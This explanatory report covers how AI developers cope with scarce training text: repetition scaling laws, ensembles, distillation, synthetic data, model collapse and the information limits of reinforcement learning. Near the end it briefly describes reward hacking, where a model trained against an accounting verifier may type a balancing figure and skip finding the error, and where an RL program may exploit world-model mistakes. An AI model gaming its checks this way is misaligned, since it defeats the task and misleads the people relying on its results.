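No published figure shows that a single training run has used all the text on the public web. According to Epoch AI, the largest training run of known or estimated size is that of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If all of that compute had gone into pretraining, a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter would imply about 40 trillion tokens. Ten times that ratio, as with the larger Llama 3 model, would imply about 130 trillion. The real numbers are probably lower because some of the compute went to RL. Dwarkesh Patel's figure for frontier models, tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, covers the same range.

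The forecast is broadly on course. Grok 4 used about a hundredth of the compute at which Epoch AI expected human text to run out. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate a hundredfold increase takes just under three years, which again gives a date of 2028. Developers may have trained larger models without disclosing it.

Text has also become harder to access. The Brazilian magazine Exame, in *Quanto custa treinar uma IA?* (2026), cites surveys in which about 79% of large news sites block the programs that AI companies use to collect web pages. The article does not name the surveys, and the figure covers only large news sites, not all text. Companies still have the copies they already collected, but blocking makes it harder to collect new articles, which models need to learn about recent events.

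Publishers are now selling some of this access. Exame puts News Corp's licensing agreements at about $400 million and Reddit's at about $60 million a year. These deals buy fairly little text. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that Reddit had accumulated about 600 billion tokens of posts and comments, or 4% of the amount Meta used for Llama 3. AI companies have also ordered 1,000 to one million used books at a time, the Chinese outlet TMTPost reported in July 2026 in *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* (AI companies are buying up old books). A million books of 100,000 words each contain about 130 billion tokens, less than 1% of Llama 3's training set. Companies presumably pay for such small additions because of their quality or coverage.

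Text is scarcer in some languages than in others. Chinese accounts for only 1.3% of web content, according to Stan (2026) in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, and the Chinese government plans to build national datasets by 2028. If the 1.3% share also holds for tokens, Epoch AI's estimate of the web's size implies about 7 trillion Chinese tokens before filtering and perhaps 1 to 3 trillion after it. A developer training a model mainly on Chinese text would run short of data much sooner than one working in English.

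Private text is more plentiful. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that closed social media platforms and messaging services each held on the order of a quadrillion (1,000 trillion) tokens. Using all of it would delay exhaustion by only about a year and a half, because demand grows so fast. They considered large-scale use unlikely because it would violate users' privacy, the text is probably low quality, and competing companies control different parts of it. Paying people to write more is even less practical. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

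In a livestream reported in TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'*, Musk claimed that AI training had already used up "basically the cumulative sum of human knowledge", and he expected synthetic data to take over. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has made a milder claim. The South Korean newspaper Asia Business Daily reported in January 2026, in *더 배울 것 없는 AI, 인간 필요 없어질까* (Will AI with nothing left to learn still need people?), that in his view developers have mined most of the internet and greater scale alone will hardly be enough for the next advance. Neither gave a token count. Their statements are compatible with Epoch AI's estimate if they meant that the most useful text has been used, while large amounts of ordinary web text remain.

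### Why scores kept rising

Models have continued to improve on tests of ability while new text has become harder to get. They improved partly because training sets were still growing and developers learned to choose text better. Villalobos and colleagues cite an experiment by Marion and colleagues in which the best model was trained on only half of an already filtered web collection. Better training methods also reduced the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about 2.5 a year, though this estimate has a wide margin of error. Since 2025, more of the gains have come from RL and other training after pretraining.

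The Chinchilla law suggests that additional ordinary text has become less valuable. With the refitted constants, the data term falls from 0.13 at GPT-3's 300 billion tokens to 0.03 at Llama 3's 15 trillion. Ten times as much text as Llama 3 had would lower the loss by less than 0.02, though the comparison of Gopher and Chinchilla showed that a difference of that size can still matter. These figures are rough because the models used different text and the original experiments stopped at 500 billion tokens.

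Rising scores therefore show that developers had other ways to make progress, which counts against the view that AI would stall as soon as easy text ran short. Text may still be a constraint, however. Ruling that out would require knowing whether models would have improved faster with several times more good text, and developers have not published such a comparison at the frontier. The newer methods also work best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. High scores in mathematics are weak evidence about whether there is enough data for fields such as nursing or negotiation, where much of the skill is never written down and checking is difficult.

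## Getting more learning from the same data

A developer with a fixed collection of text can use extra compute to train a model on the text more than once, train several models on it separately and combine their predictions, or generate new text based on it. Researchers have tested all three methods and found that they save data, but the largest savings come from very small experiments and require a great deal of computation.

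### Repetition

One pass through the training text is an epoch. Most early large language models trained for a single epoch, so nobody knew precisely how much further passes would help. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) tested this by training more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters. In one comparison, two models with 8.7 billion parameters each processed 178 billion tokens. The model trained for four epochs on 44 billion distinct tokens had only 0.5% higher loss on new text than the model trained for one epoch on 178 billion distinct tokens.

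The value of repetition then fades, according to a formula the team fitted to its results:

D_eff = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and D_eff is the number of fresh tokens that would be equally useful. The estimated value of the constant R* is about 15. Four epochs are therefore as useful as one pass over about 3.7 times as much distinct text, and 16 epochs are as useful as one pass over about 10.5 times as much. The limit, however many epochs are used, is about 16 times.

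Training for too many epochs causes overfitting, in which the model gets worse at predicting new text. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained models for 44 epochs, the loss on new text began to rise partway through, which their formula does not allow for. On the first pass, a model can lower its loss only by learning patterns that carry over to text it hasn't seen, but on later passes it can also memorize the training text. Suppose the phrase "the harbour master of" appears once in the collection, followed by "Esbjerg". After enough passes, the model may give Esbjerg a probability near 1. This lowers its loss on the training text, but new text will usually name another town. If the model now gives that town a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.05, its loss on that token rises from 3.0 to 6.9.

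Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added this harm to the Chinchilla law. The simplest version of their formula is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

The first three terms are the Chinchilla law, with repeated tokens counted as if they were new. The last term is the extra loss from overfitting, and P is a constant fitted to the experiments. This extra loss rises with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per distinct token, because a larger model can memorise more and a smaller dataset contains less to learn. In the most detailed version of the formula, each additional epoch adds more of this loss than the one before.

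Muennighoff and colleagues recommend spending most extra compute on more epochs, while Lovelace and colleagues recommend a larger model and fewer epochs. Lovelace and colleagues compared the two recipes using 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Following the earlier law, they trained a model with 950 million parameters for seven epochs, and it reached a perplexity of 19.3. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.) Following their own law, they trained a model with 2.2 billion parameters for three epochs, and it reached 17.7. The largest model in these experiments was far smaller than a frontier model, so the comparison doesn't settle which advice is better at the frontier.

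### Regularization, ensembles and distillation

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how well a model could do with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. They used 200 million tokens of web text, roughly the length of 1,500 books. Their standard recipe was to repeat the text and enlarge the model, tuning the number of epochs for each model size. The results soon stopped improving, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They also pointed out that Muennighoff's team had left out most of the overfitted runs when fitting its formula, which therefore makes heavy repetition look safer than it is.

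Their first change was stronger regularization, which discourages a model from memorising its training data. They used weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. A parameter stays large only if many examples keep pushing it up, so the effect of an oddity that appears once tends to fade. Developers usually set weight decay to 0.1, but the best setting for their larger models was 3.2. With this change, larger models were consistently better than smaller ones. A curve fitted to four model sizes suggested that an infinitely large model would reach a loss of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the standard recipe.

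They then trained ensembles, which are groups of models whose predictions are averaged. The models in an ensemble learn from the same text, but with different random starting points and a different order of examples. Each model makes some mistakes of its own, and averaging reduces their effect. If one model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.02, their losses are 0.7 and 3.9, or 2.3 on average. The averaged probability is 0.26, which has a loss of 1.3. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

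Kim and colleagues expressed the improvements as a saving in data, meaning how many times more text the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss:

| Recipe | Data saving | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One model with 1.4 billion parameters, strong weight decay | 2.09 times | Measured |
| One infinitely large model, strong weight decay | 2.29 times | Extrapolated |
| Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each | 3.75 times | Measured |
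| Infinitely many infinitely large models | 5.17 times | Extrapolated |

The often-quoted figure of 5.17 is an estimate for an infinite ensemble of infinitely large models, which nobody could build. For each of four model sizes, the researchers extended a curve from ensembles of up to five models to infinitely many. They then extended a second curve through those four results to infinite model size. The measured saving of 3.75 is more reliable. Both figures are savings beyond those from ordinary repetition of the data, because the standard recipe already used it.

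An ensemble of eight models needs about eight times as much computation to generate each token. Distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, avoids most of this extra computation. The researchers had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate a large amount of text without any prompt. They then trained a single 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. This model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the best ordinary model of its size, with a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the ordinary model.

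### Recipes from 2026

Later work has improved these recipes, partly through NanoGPT Slowrun, a contest run by the research group Q Labs. Entrants train a language model on 100 million tokens and try to reach the lowest loss on new text, with data as the main constraint. The paper *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) describes Q Labs' own method, which reduces the compute that large ensembles need.

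Their program saves copies of a model during training instead of training every member from scratch. It starts each cycle with large parameter adjustments, shrinks them over two epochs, and saves a copy. Returning to large adjustments in the next cycle pushes the model towards a different solution. From early in the run, each model also learns from the copy saved before it. The program then uses a small set of held-out text to decide how much weight to give each copy's predictions. It often gives more weight to copies that do worse individually but make different mistakes. When it could keep only eight copies, it kept just two of the eight that did best individually.

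Eight independently trained models, each with 1.8 billion parameters and trained for 32 epochs, reached a loss of 3.048. The new method matched this after about 56 epochs in total instead of 256, then reached 3.003 after 256 epochs and 2.987 after 960. Mandal and colleagues calculate that the last result is equivalent to having 12.9 times as much data. But the eight ordinary models were already equivalent to about 10 times as much data, so most of the gain came from ensembling and strong regularization, which were not new. Kim's team used a different reference recipe, so 12.9 and 5.17 are not comparable. Q Labs set the contest and reported the score, so independent replication would make the result more convincing.

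Xu and colleagues found a smaller improvement that works with a single model. During training, they hide random tokens in the input and have the model predict the next token, alongside ordinary training on the full text. This makes it harder for the model to recall a passage from its exact wording. Even with strong weight decay already in place, hiding tokens helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct data, but it requires a second pass through the network for each batch.

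The same experiments weakened earlier findings that diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens throughout a passage, learn more from scarce text than standard models, which predict from left to right. Xu and colleagues reproduced the advantage with ordinary weight decay, where a diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60 and a standard model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model reached 3.48 and the standard model 3.42. The diffusion figure is an upper bound on the true loss, so the standard model may not be better, but most of the original gap came from training the standard model with too little weight decay.

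*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, October 2026) reported a problem with the advice from Lovelace's team. With 100 million tokens of data, following that advice gives the lowest predicted loss at a compute budget of roughly 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and larger budgets increase the loss. A developer could leave the extra compute unused, but a good recipe should be able to benefit from it.

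Baron and colleagues blame two choices by Lovelace's team, which kept weight decay fixed as models and the number of epochs grew, and considered only single models. Lovelace's team did find that strong weight decay reduced the overfitting penalty by about 70%, but did not adjust the setting for each run. After testing 110 combinations of data, model size and epochs, Baron's team found that weight decay should be multiplied by about 2.5 when the number of epochs quadruples, and by about 1.3 when model size doubles. Adjusting weight decay this way delayed the rise in loss, and adding ensembles prevented it, at least within the range tested. The combined recipe reached a loss of 3.27 with 10¹⁹ FLOP, compared with 3.35 for the earlier recipe, and a loss below 3.20 with 10²⁰ FLOP.

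### The cost at larger scales

Kim's team tested collections of 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens and found similar proportional savings throughout, so they predict that the savings will persist with more data. That is plausible, but their collections differed in size by a factor of only eight, and Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens are over 9,000 times their largest collection.

Compute is a more immediate obstacle. In the best ensemble Kim measured, each model had seven parameters per distinct token. At the same ratio, a developer with 15 trillion tokens would need five models of about 105 trillion parameters each. Training one of them for a single epoch would take about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly 20 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

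Baron's team estimates that ensembles become worthwhile when compute exceeds about 1.4 × 10⁴ × U^1.9 FLOP, where U is the number of tokens in the dataset. The threshold is about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for 100 million tokens and about 1.5 × 10²⁹ for 15 trillion. The second figure is 300 times Grok 4's compute, and frontier training would reach it in three to four years if its compute kept growing fivefold a year. This rule of thumb comes from datasets of at most 400 million tokens, so the estimate for 15 trillion could easily be wrong by a large factor. Still, it suggests that a developer with plenty of ordinary text gains more, for now, from a larger model or fresh text than from an ensemble.

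The methods are practical where the collection is small, as in a specialised field or a language with few speakers. Kim and colleagues tried them on mathematics, starting from a pretrained Llama model with 3 billion parameters. An ensemble of eight copies trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text scored 40.6% on average across three tests, while one copy trained on all 73 billion available tokens scored 39.2%. The researchers call this a 17.5-fold saving in data, but the comparison favours their method because the run on all 73 billion tokens kept its original training settings. Reducing the batch size, the number of examples used for each parameter adjustment, alone raised the score with 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, so a better-tuned run on the full collection might have beaten the ensemble.

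### Synthetic text

Another way to avoid memorisation is to vary the wording. In *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), Maini and colleagues had an existing language model rewrite web pages in other styles, such as an encyclopaedia article or a series of questions and answers. They trained new models on a mixture of the original and rewritten pages, and reported that pretraining was about three times faster. Seeing a fact in several wordings helps a model learn the fact rather than memorise a string of words. But the rewriting model had also been trained on other text, so some of its knowledge may have entered the new versions.

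Yang and colleagues (2025) largely avoided this in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*. Their method has three steps:

1. Search the collection for pairs of documents on related subjects.
2. Train a model to write the second document of a pair when given the first.
3. Run this model on documents throughout the collection and add what it writes to the pretraining data.

Ordinary pretraining treats each document separately, so it makes little direct use of how documents relate to each other. To write a good partner for an article, the model has to work out what the article is about and approach the subject differently. Yang's team compared its method with plain repetition and with an "oracle", a model trained on 20 times as much distinct text, with all three processing the same number of tokens. Training on the synthetic documents gave up to about 60% of the oracle's improvement over repetition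 on question-answering tests. This is some of the strongest evidence for synthetic pretraining text, because the models had 3 and 6 billion parameters and processed up to a trillion tokens, thousands of times more than the distinct text in the ensembling experiments. The method did use a separate, previously trained model to find the related documents, so it drew on some outside knowledge.

Training data can be useful even if it isn't about the world. Muennighoff and colleagues found that a model trained on half Python code and half text did about as well on language tasks as one trained on twice as much text. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) went further by using cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change step by step according to a rule based on their neighbours. The researchers generated many grids, each with its own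 random rule, and removed those that were too simple or too chaotic by checking how well a compression program could shrink them. They trained a language model to predict how the grids would develop before training it on ordinary text.

Training first on about 160 million tokens of grid data reduced the model's later perplexity on text by up to 6% and made it learn 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. Starting with ten times as much web text helped less. The grids contain no words or facts, so they can only have improved the model's prior. To predict a grid, the model has to infer a hidden rule from what it has seen so far and keep applying it, which also helps with reading text. When the researchers reset the parts of the network that relate tokens to one another, most of the benefit disappeared.

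### Where new information comes from

Under the data processing inequality, a principle of information theory, no calculation on a dataset can add information about where the data came from. If a collection of medical records does not reveal how common a disease is, text generated from those records won't either. This may make it seem impossible for a model to learn from its own output.

Generated text can still help if something outside the model selects it, as in RL with a program that checks answers. If the program accepts one attempted proof in 1,000, its selection supplies about ten bits of information.

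A model can also learn from a stronger "teacher" model. Kim and colleagues note that many of the best small models already learn from larger ones during pretraining. This can't extend the frontier in the same way, because the strongest model has no stronger teacher, although an ensemble can serve as one. If the teacher learned from more text than the student, this method also doesn't reduce the total amount of text required.

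The remaining possibility is that the model failed to learn something from the data it already had. Kim's team tested this by having a 300-million-parameter model generate text, then training a new model of the same size on that text and the original data, with no outside information added. The new model clearly outperformed the first and roughly matched the estimated limit for an infinitely large single model.

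Part of the explanation may be that a model's predictions contain more detail than the text it learned from. After "she poured the tea into a", the text might continue with "cup". A trained model also gives some probability to "mug" and "glass" and almost none to "theorem", which shows which words can replace one another. A student trained on the full list of probabilities learns this from one example, instead of the many it would need if it were given only the word "cup". Mandal and colleagues pass on the full list from each saved copy to the next. Leaving out this step raised their final loss from 3.003 to 3.028, which erased more than half of the improvement over the eight ordinary models. Kim's student was trained only on sampled text, so it must have benefited in some other way. One theory is that a student combines what its teacher learned with what it learns from its own random starting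 point, which makes it a small ensemble.

### Model collapse

Training on generated text can also make models worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model, with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles and had it write continuations for passages throughout the collection. They trained the next model on those continuations and repeated the process for several generations. The models got worse at predicting real text, and later ones sometimes produced repetitive nonsense. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits. Performance declined much less when the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in each generation.

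Rare material disappears first. If a fact appears in one document in 1,000, a generated collection of 1,000 documents has a 37% chance of leaving it out. The next model then can't learn the fact, and neither can any model after it. Common material survives, so each generation is a little more uniform than the last.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that collapse depends on discarding the old data. They trained sequences of small language models on children's stories. The loss rose when each generation's text replaced everything before it, but not when they added the new text to the original stories and all earlier generated text.

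A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a researcher measures the heights of 100 people and calculates the average. She then invents 100 people whose heights vary around that average as much as real people's do, calculates a new average from them, and continues in the same way. If she uses only the latest group, every round adds an independent error of the same typical size. After 100 rounds, the expected squared error is 100 times what it was at the start. If she keeps everyone, the new error in round i has a weight of only 1/i in the overall average, so the expected squared error is the original error multiplied by

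1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Gerstgrasser's team proved the same limit for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. Keeping the real measurements prevents collapse, but adding invented people never makes the estimate better than it was after the first round.

Kim and colleagues object that the experiments held neither the amount of data nor compute constant, since a growing collection also takes longer to train on. Their own student model is a better-controlled test because its real data was fixed. It improved because it trained on a mix of real and generated text, though for only one generation. The Q Labs method passes predictions through a much longer chain, with up to 96 saved copies in each run, and every copy also learns from the real text. The combined loss kept falling as the total number of epochs grew, but even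 with real data, the last copies in a very long chain were individually worse.

The public web is closer to the case in which old data stays available, because human text remains online after models add to it. The risk is greater for recent events and new fields, because if models write most of the first articles on a subject, there is little earlier human text to preserve.

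## How many attempts learning by trial and error needs

Reinforcement learning generates its own data, so a shortage of text doesn't stop it. The difficulty is the number of attempts it needs, which depends mostly on how often the learner already succeeds and how much it can learn from each attempt.

### Why the number is so large

Suppose a developer wants a language model to fix software bugs. In each attempt the model reads files, edits code and runs commands, perhaps 100 actions in all. Then a program runs tests and returns a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this reward sparse because the model gets a single number after a long series of actions.

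If an attempt takes 100 actions and ends in a single score, the score doesn't show which actions mattered. This is called the credit assignment problem. Policy gradients, the usual methods for language models, make every action in a successful attempt more likely and every action in a failed attempt less likely, even the good ones. These errors average out over many attempts, because useful actions appear more often in successes than in failures. If 100 choices affected the result equally and independently, each would account for 1% of the variation in results, and it would take about 400 attempts to distinguish its effect from chance. With 1,000 choices, it would take about 4,000.

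The learner also has to find a successful course of action before the training program can reinforce it, which is called the problem of exploration. If a task has ten steps and four options at each step, only one of which is right, a learner that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts (4¹⁰). If it received a reward after every correct step, it could find the steps one at a time, in about 40 attempts.

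Rewarding intermediate steps could therefore help, but only if someone knows which steps are right. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) notes that such rewards for programming require domain-specific engineering, whereas a model that trains on existing programs sees the correct token at every position. *RAPID* (2025), a paper on RL for small language models, doesn't use intermediate rewards, citing DeepSeek's finding that it is hard to predict whether an unfinished answer is on the right track.

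### Bits per attempt

Information theory limits how much a pass-or-fail result can reveal. If attempts succeed with probability p, each result carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, where one bit is the information in the toss of a fair coin. The more predictable the result, the less it reveals.

| Success rate | Information per attempt, at most | Average attempts to first success | Chance that 16 attempts include both a success and a failure |
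|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 2 | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 10 | 81% |
| 1% | 0.081 bits | 100 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.011 bits | 1,000 | 1.6% |

The last column matters for GRPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. GRPO learns only from differences between attempts at the same problem, so it learns nothing when all 16 attempts pass or all 16 fail.

When attempts seldom succeed, nearly all the information comes from the successes. If 0.1% of attempts succeed, a failure provides about 0.0014 bits of information and a success provides about 10 bits. If the problem has only one right answer, a worked solution from an expert provides those 10 bits immediately and saves about 1,000 attempts. This helps explain why developers pay for demonstrations.

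Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, compared reinforcement learning (RL) with pretraining in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Language models choose each token from a vocabulary of about 50,000 to 100,000, so a token of text carries at most about 16 bits of information. Late in pretraining, when the model can already predict much of the text, a token carries perhaps 3 bits. In RL, the model must write an entire answer to get one bit of information or less. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition, or less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, Ord guesses that OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, needed around a million tokens per task. He concludes that RL gives a model 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information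 per hour of training than pretraining does.

Dwarkesh Patel made a similar argument in 2025, with more emphasis on the success rate. Scaling laws suggest that each tenfold improvement in the success rate takes roughly the same amount of compute. A model that starts at one success in 100,000 needs four such improvements to reach 10%, and until then most attempts provide very little information. A model that succeeds 99.9% of the time also gets only 0.011 bits per attempt, so Ord suggests that training for very high reliability could take a lot of compute too.

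*LoRA Without Regret*, by John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, gives a total of 5.3 million attempts for DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero, an experimental version of its reasoning model. The training ran for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question. Those attempts provided at most 5.3 million bits of information, less than a megabyte. Chinchilla's pretraining text provided about 4 trillion bits, by Ord's figure of 3 bits per token.

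An attempt can teach the model only one bit, even though it contains thousands of tokens, because the model wrote those tokens itself and without a reward they don't show what the task requires. In a policy gradient, the attempt determines a direction for adjusting the parameters, and the reward determines only whether to move in that direction or the opposite one, and how far. Thinking Machines Lab notes that this limit may apply only to policy gradients. An algorithm that also learned to predict how the environment responds could learn much more from the same attempt.

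### Why a few bits can be enough

In practice, RL often improves language models quickly. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay its author describes as speculative, says that large gains can appear after as few as ten training steps, each with many attempts. Its explanation is that every bit of reward concerns success at the task, while most of the information in pretraining text concerns matters such as how a particular writer phrased a sentence. Ord conceded the same point in his own article, noting that the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is worth very little.

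The essay also compares RL with training a model to imitate its own successful attempts. Imitation provides a signal at every token, so it should do much better than RL if only the number of bits mattered. The essay reports that it does worse, but cites no experiment showing this.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They froze the roughly 7 billion parameters of a Qwen model and added 13 trainable numbers, each controlling a fixed pattern of changes across the network. At 16 bits each, the 13 numbers hold 208 bits. RL on 7,500 school mathematics problems raised the model's accuracy from 76% to 91%, while supervised training on worked solutions, with the same 13 numbers, reached only 83%. With 120 numbers, RL reached 95% and supervised training 84%.

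Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training wastes capacity because a worked solution doesn't show which parts matter, so the model has to store the wording along with the method. In reinforcement learning, features that help earn the reward accumulate over repeated attempts, and the others cancel out.

Thirteen numbers can't contain much mathematics, so the model must have been close to solving these problems already. It may have been closer than the headline figure suggests, because the paper also quotes earlier work in which the same model, before this training, scored 88% on the same test. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning how to present answers. Morris and colleagues also mention signs that Qwen models saw similar problems in pretraining. Their results on six mathematics tests, most of them harder, are more convincing. On those tests, training 196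 numbers produced 87% of the improvement that came from training all 7.6 billion parameters.

These results are broadly consistent with Ord's calculation. Rewards supply far too little information for RL to teach a model English from nothing, but RL works well when the model needs only a small adjustment. Developers increasingly prepare models for RL with mid-training, a stage after pretraining in which the model learns from text that resembles the target task, such as records of software being used. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* argues that mid-training helps because it leaves RL with less to change and raises the initial success rate. If the rate rises from 0.1% to 10%, each attempt can provide about 40 times as much information.

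It is less clear how far this can go. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's published results to estimate that RL compute has to grow 10,000-fold to produce the same gain as a 100-fold increase in the compute a model uses when answering. RL started from a very small base, so increases of that size were affordable at first, but he expects them to become impractical soon. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the data on RL scaling is thin and that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly. Both points are reasonable, and the thin data makes the 10,000-fold figure a rough guide at best.

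### From years of play to two hours

Before language models, developers usually began RL with random parameters, so the program had to learn everything from its attempts, including how to see. DeepMind's DQN (2015), which learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen, trained on 200 million frames of each game. That is 38.5 days of continuous play, according to *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021). The total for all 49 games is about 5.2 years.

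Later programs used much more. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021) found projects that used up to 90 billion frames per game, or 47.6 years of play. It estimated that the best results on Atari doubled about every 12 months with no limit on frames, but only every 23 months with a limit of 200 million. Much of the progress therefore came from playing more. AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, first imitated about 18 years of human games and then played for the equivalent of some 13,000 years.

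As with AlphaZero, fast simulation greatly shortened the elapsed time. *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021) showed that one graphics card could get through DQN's 38 days of play in nine hours.

### Learning inside a world model

A learner can reduce the number of real attempts it needs by using them to train a world model, a network that predicts what the learner will observe after an action. Even a failed attempt helps train the model because it shows how the environment responds. The learner can then practise inside the model, where attempts require only compute.

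Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, combined this idea with a search like the one AlphaZero used, but without giving the program any rules. The program works as follows:

1. It plays for a while and stores what happened.
2. It trains a network to compress each screen into a short summary and to predict the next summary and reward after any action.
3. Before each move in the real game, it uses the network to imagine several courses of action and picks the most promising one.
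4. It trains its own first guesses to match the results of this search. It also repeats the search on old experience with its latest network, which gives it new lessons from the same play.

The program played Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that allows only 100,000 decisions per game, or about two hours of play. DQN had 500 times as much. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human reference player scores 1, the program's mean score was 2.43 and its median was 1.29.

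The program's scores varied widely around this average. It beat the human player in 15 of the 26 games. Breakout and Demon Attack account for about 40% of the mean, because it scored more than 12 on the human scale in each. In the detective game Private Eye, it scored about 100 points, compared with 69,571 for the human. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, it scored zero, though several older methods scored above 20 with the same two hours of play. That was therefore enough data to learn something about the game. The likely problem was exploration, since the program earns nothing until the chicken reaches the other side.

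The compute needed for planning depends heavily on the method. On simulated control tasks, a program by Wang and colleagues performed about as well as another method while using 32 imagined states per search instead of 9,216. Its advantage over other programs narrowed when all of them had more data, as one would expect if its main strength is learning more from limited experience.

The Dreamer programs use a world model differently, practising in it at length and then acting without searching. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) presented the first program to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples. Experienced players take about 20 minutes to find diamonds, while the program needed up to 100 million steps of live play, or about 58 days at the game's normal speed.

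Its successor, Dreamer 4, never played the game during training. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, started with 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing, including their mouse and keyboard actions. The network first learned to predict how the picture would change after each action. It then learned to imitate players completing any of 20 tasks, and to recognise when a task was complete. In the last phase, it generated possible continuations of recorded scenes, and RL reinforced the actions that led to success in them. A penalty kept its behaviour close to the recorded behaviour.

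The researchers then tested Dreamer 4 in the real game for 1,000 one-hour sessions. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of them and found diamonds in 0.7%, or about seven sessions. A general-purpose vision and language model that they had trained to imitate the same recordings made an iron pickaxe in 11%. OpenAI's earlier program was trained on about 100 times as much video, but the most advanced item it made regularly was sticks.

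Dreamer 4 also had help from the researchers, who guided it through a fixed sequence of subgoals, and from the people in the recordings, who knew how to play and had already done much of the exploring. Its 2,541 hours of recordings are more than the roughly 1,400 hours that the earlier Dreamer played live, though that program had simpler controls. Dreamer 4 therefore did not reduce the total amount of experience, but it replaced a half-trained program's attempts in the world with recordings of competent people, which is valuable for a robot that could break things while learning.

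The data for a world model may also become easier to obtain, because most of it could be ordinary video with no record of the actions. When Hafner and colleagues removed the mouse and keyboard data from all but 100 hours of video, the model still predicted the effects of actions nearly as well.

Learning inside a model takes a lot of compute, and the model makes errors. Hafner and colleagues trained networks with 2 billion parameters on 256 to 1,024 of Google's TPU chips to learn a single video game. The finished model could use only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason. These mistakes matter because RL reinforces whatever earns a reward in the model. For example, if a stone sometimes turns into a diamond in the model, the program may learn to collect stones.

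RL for language models mostly hasn't used these techniques. According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, published in July 2026, developers have tried game-playing methods such as replaying old attempts and predicting future rewards, but simple policy gradients work better. Language models seem to be far more sensitive than the game programs to training on data from earlier versions of themselves. They also need a world model less for programming, because a computer can run code quickly and exactly, and a network that imitated the computer would be slower and less accurate. A learned model would be more useful for tasks such as negotiating with customers, where real responses are slow and expensive to get, but those responses are also harder to predict.

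### Environments, verifiers and the people who build them

Training a language model with RL requires a large supply of tasks. The model attempts each task in an RL environment, which includes a verifier that scores the attempt. For an accounting task, the environment might also include a folder of invoices, a working spreadsheet program, and an instruction to find out why the accounts don't balance.

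To build such an environment, an accountant first devises a realistic case and solves it. An engineer then makes a copy of the software that can be reset to the same starting point thousands of times, and writes the verifier. Someone also has to run the current model on the task to check that it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Finally, someone has to try to cheat the verifier, because if it checks only the final total, for example, the model may learn to type in a balancing figure without finding the error.

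*Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) lists several kinds of verifier. The simplest is a fixed program that extracts the answer and compares it with the correct one. Another language model can judge answers that vary in wording. Some methods work without a correct answer, for example by rewarding whichever answer most of the model's attempts agree on. This saves an expert's time but also reinforces any mistake that the model makes consistently. Researchers have also tried random rewards, which carry no information about the task. If a model improves with those, the training must be bringing out an ability it already had.

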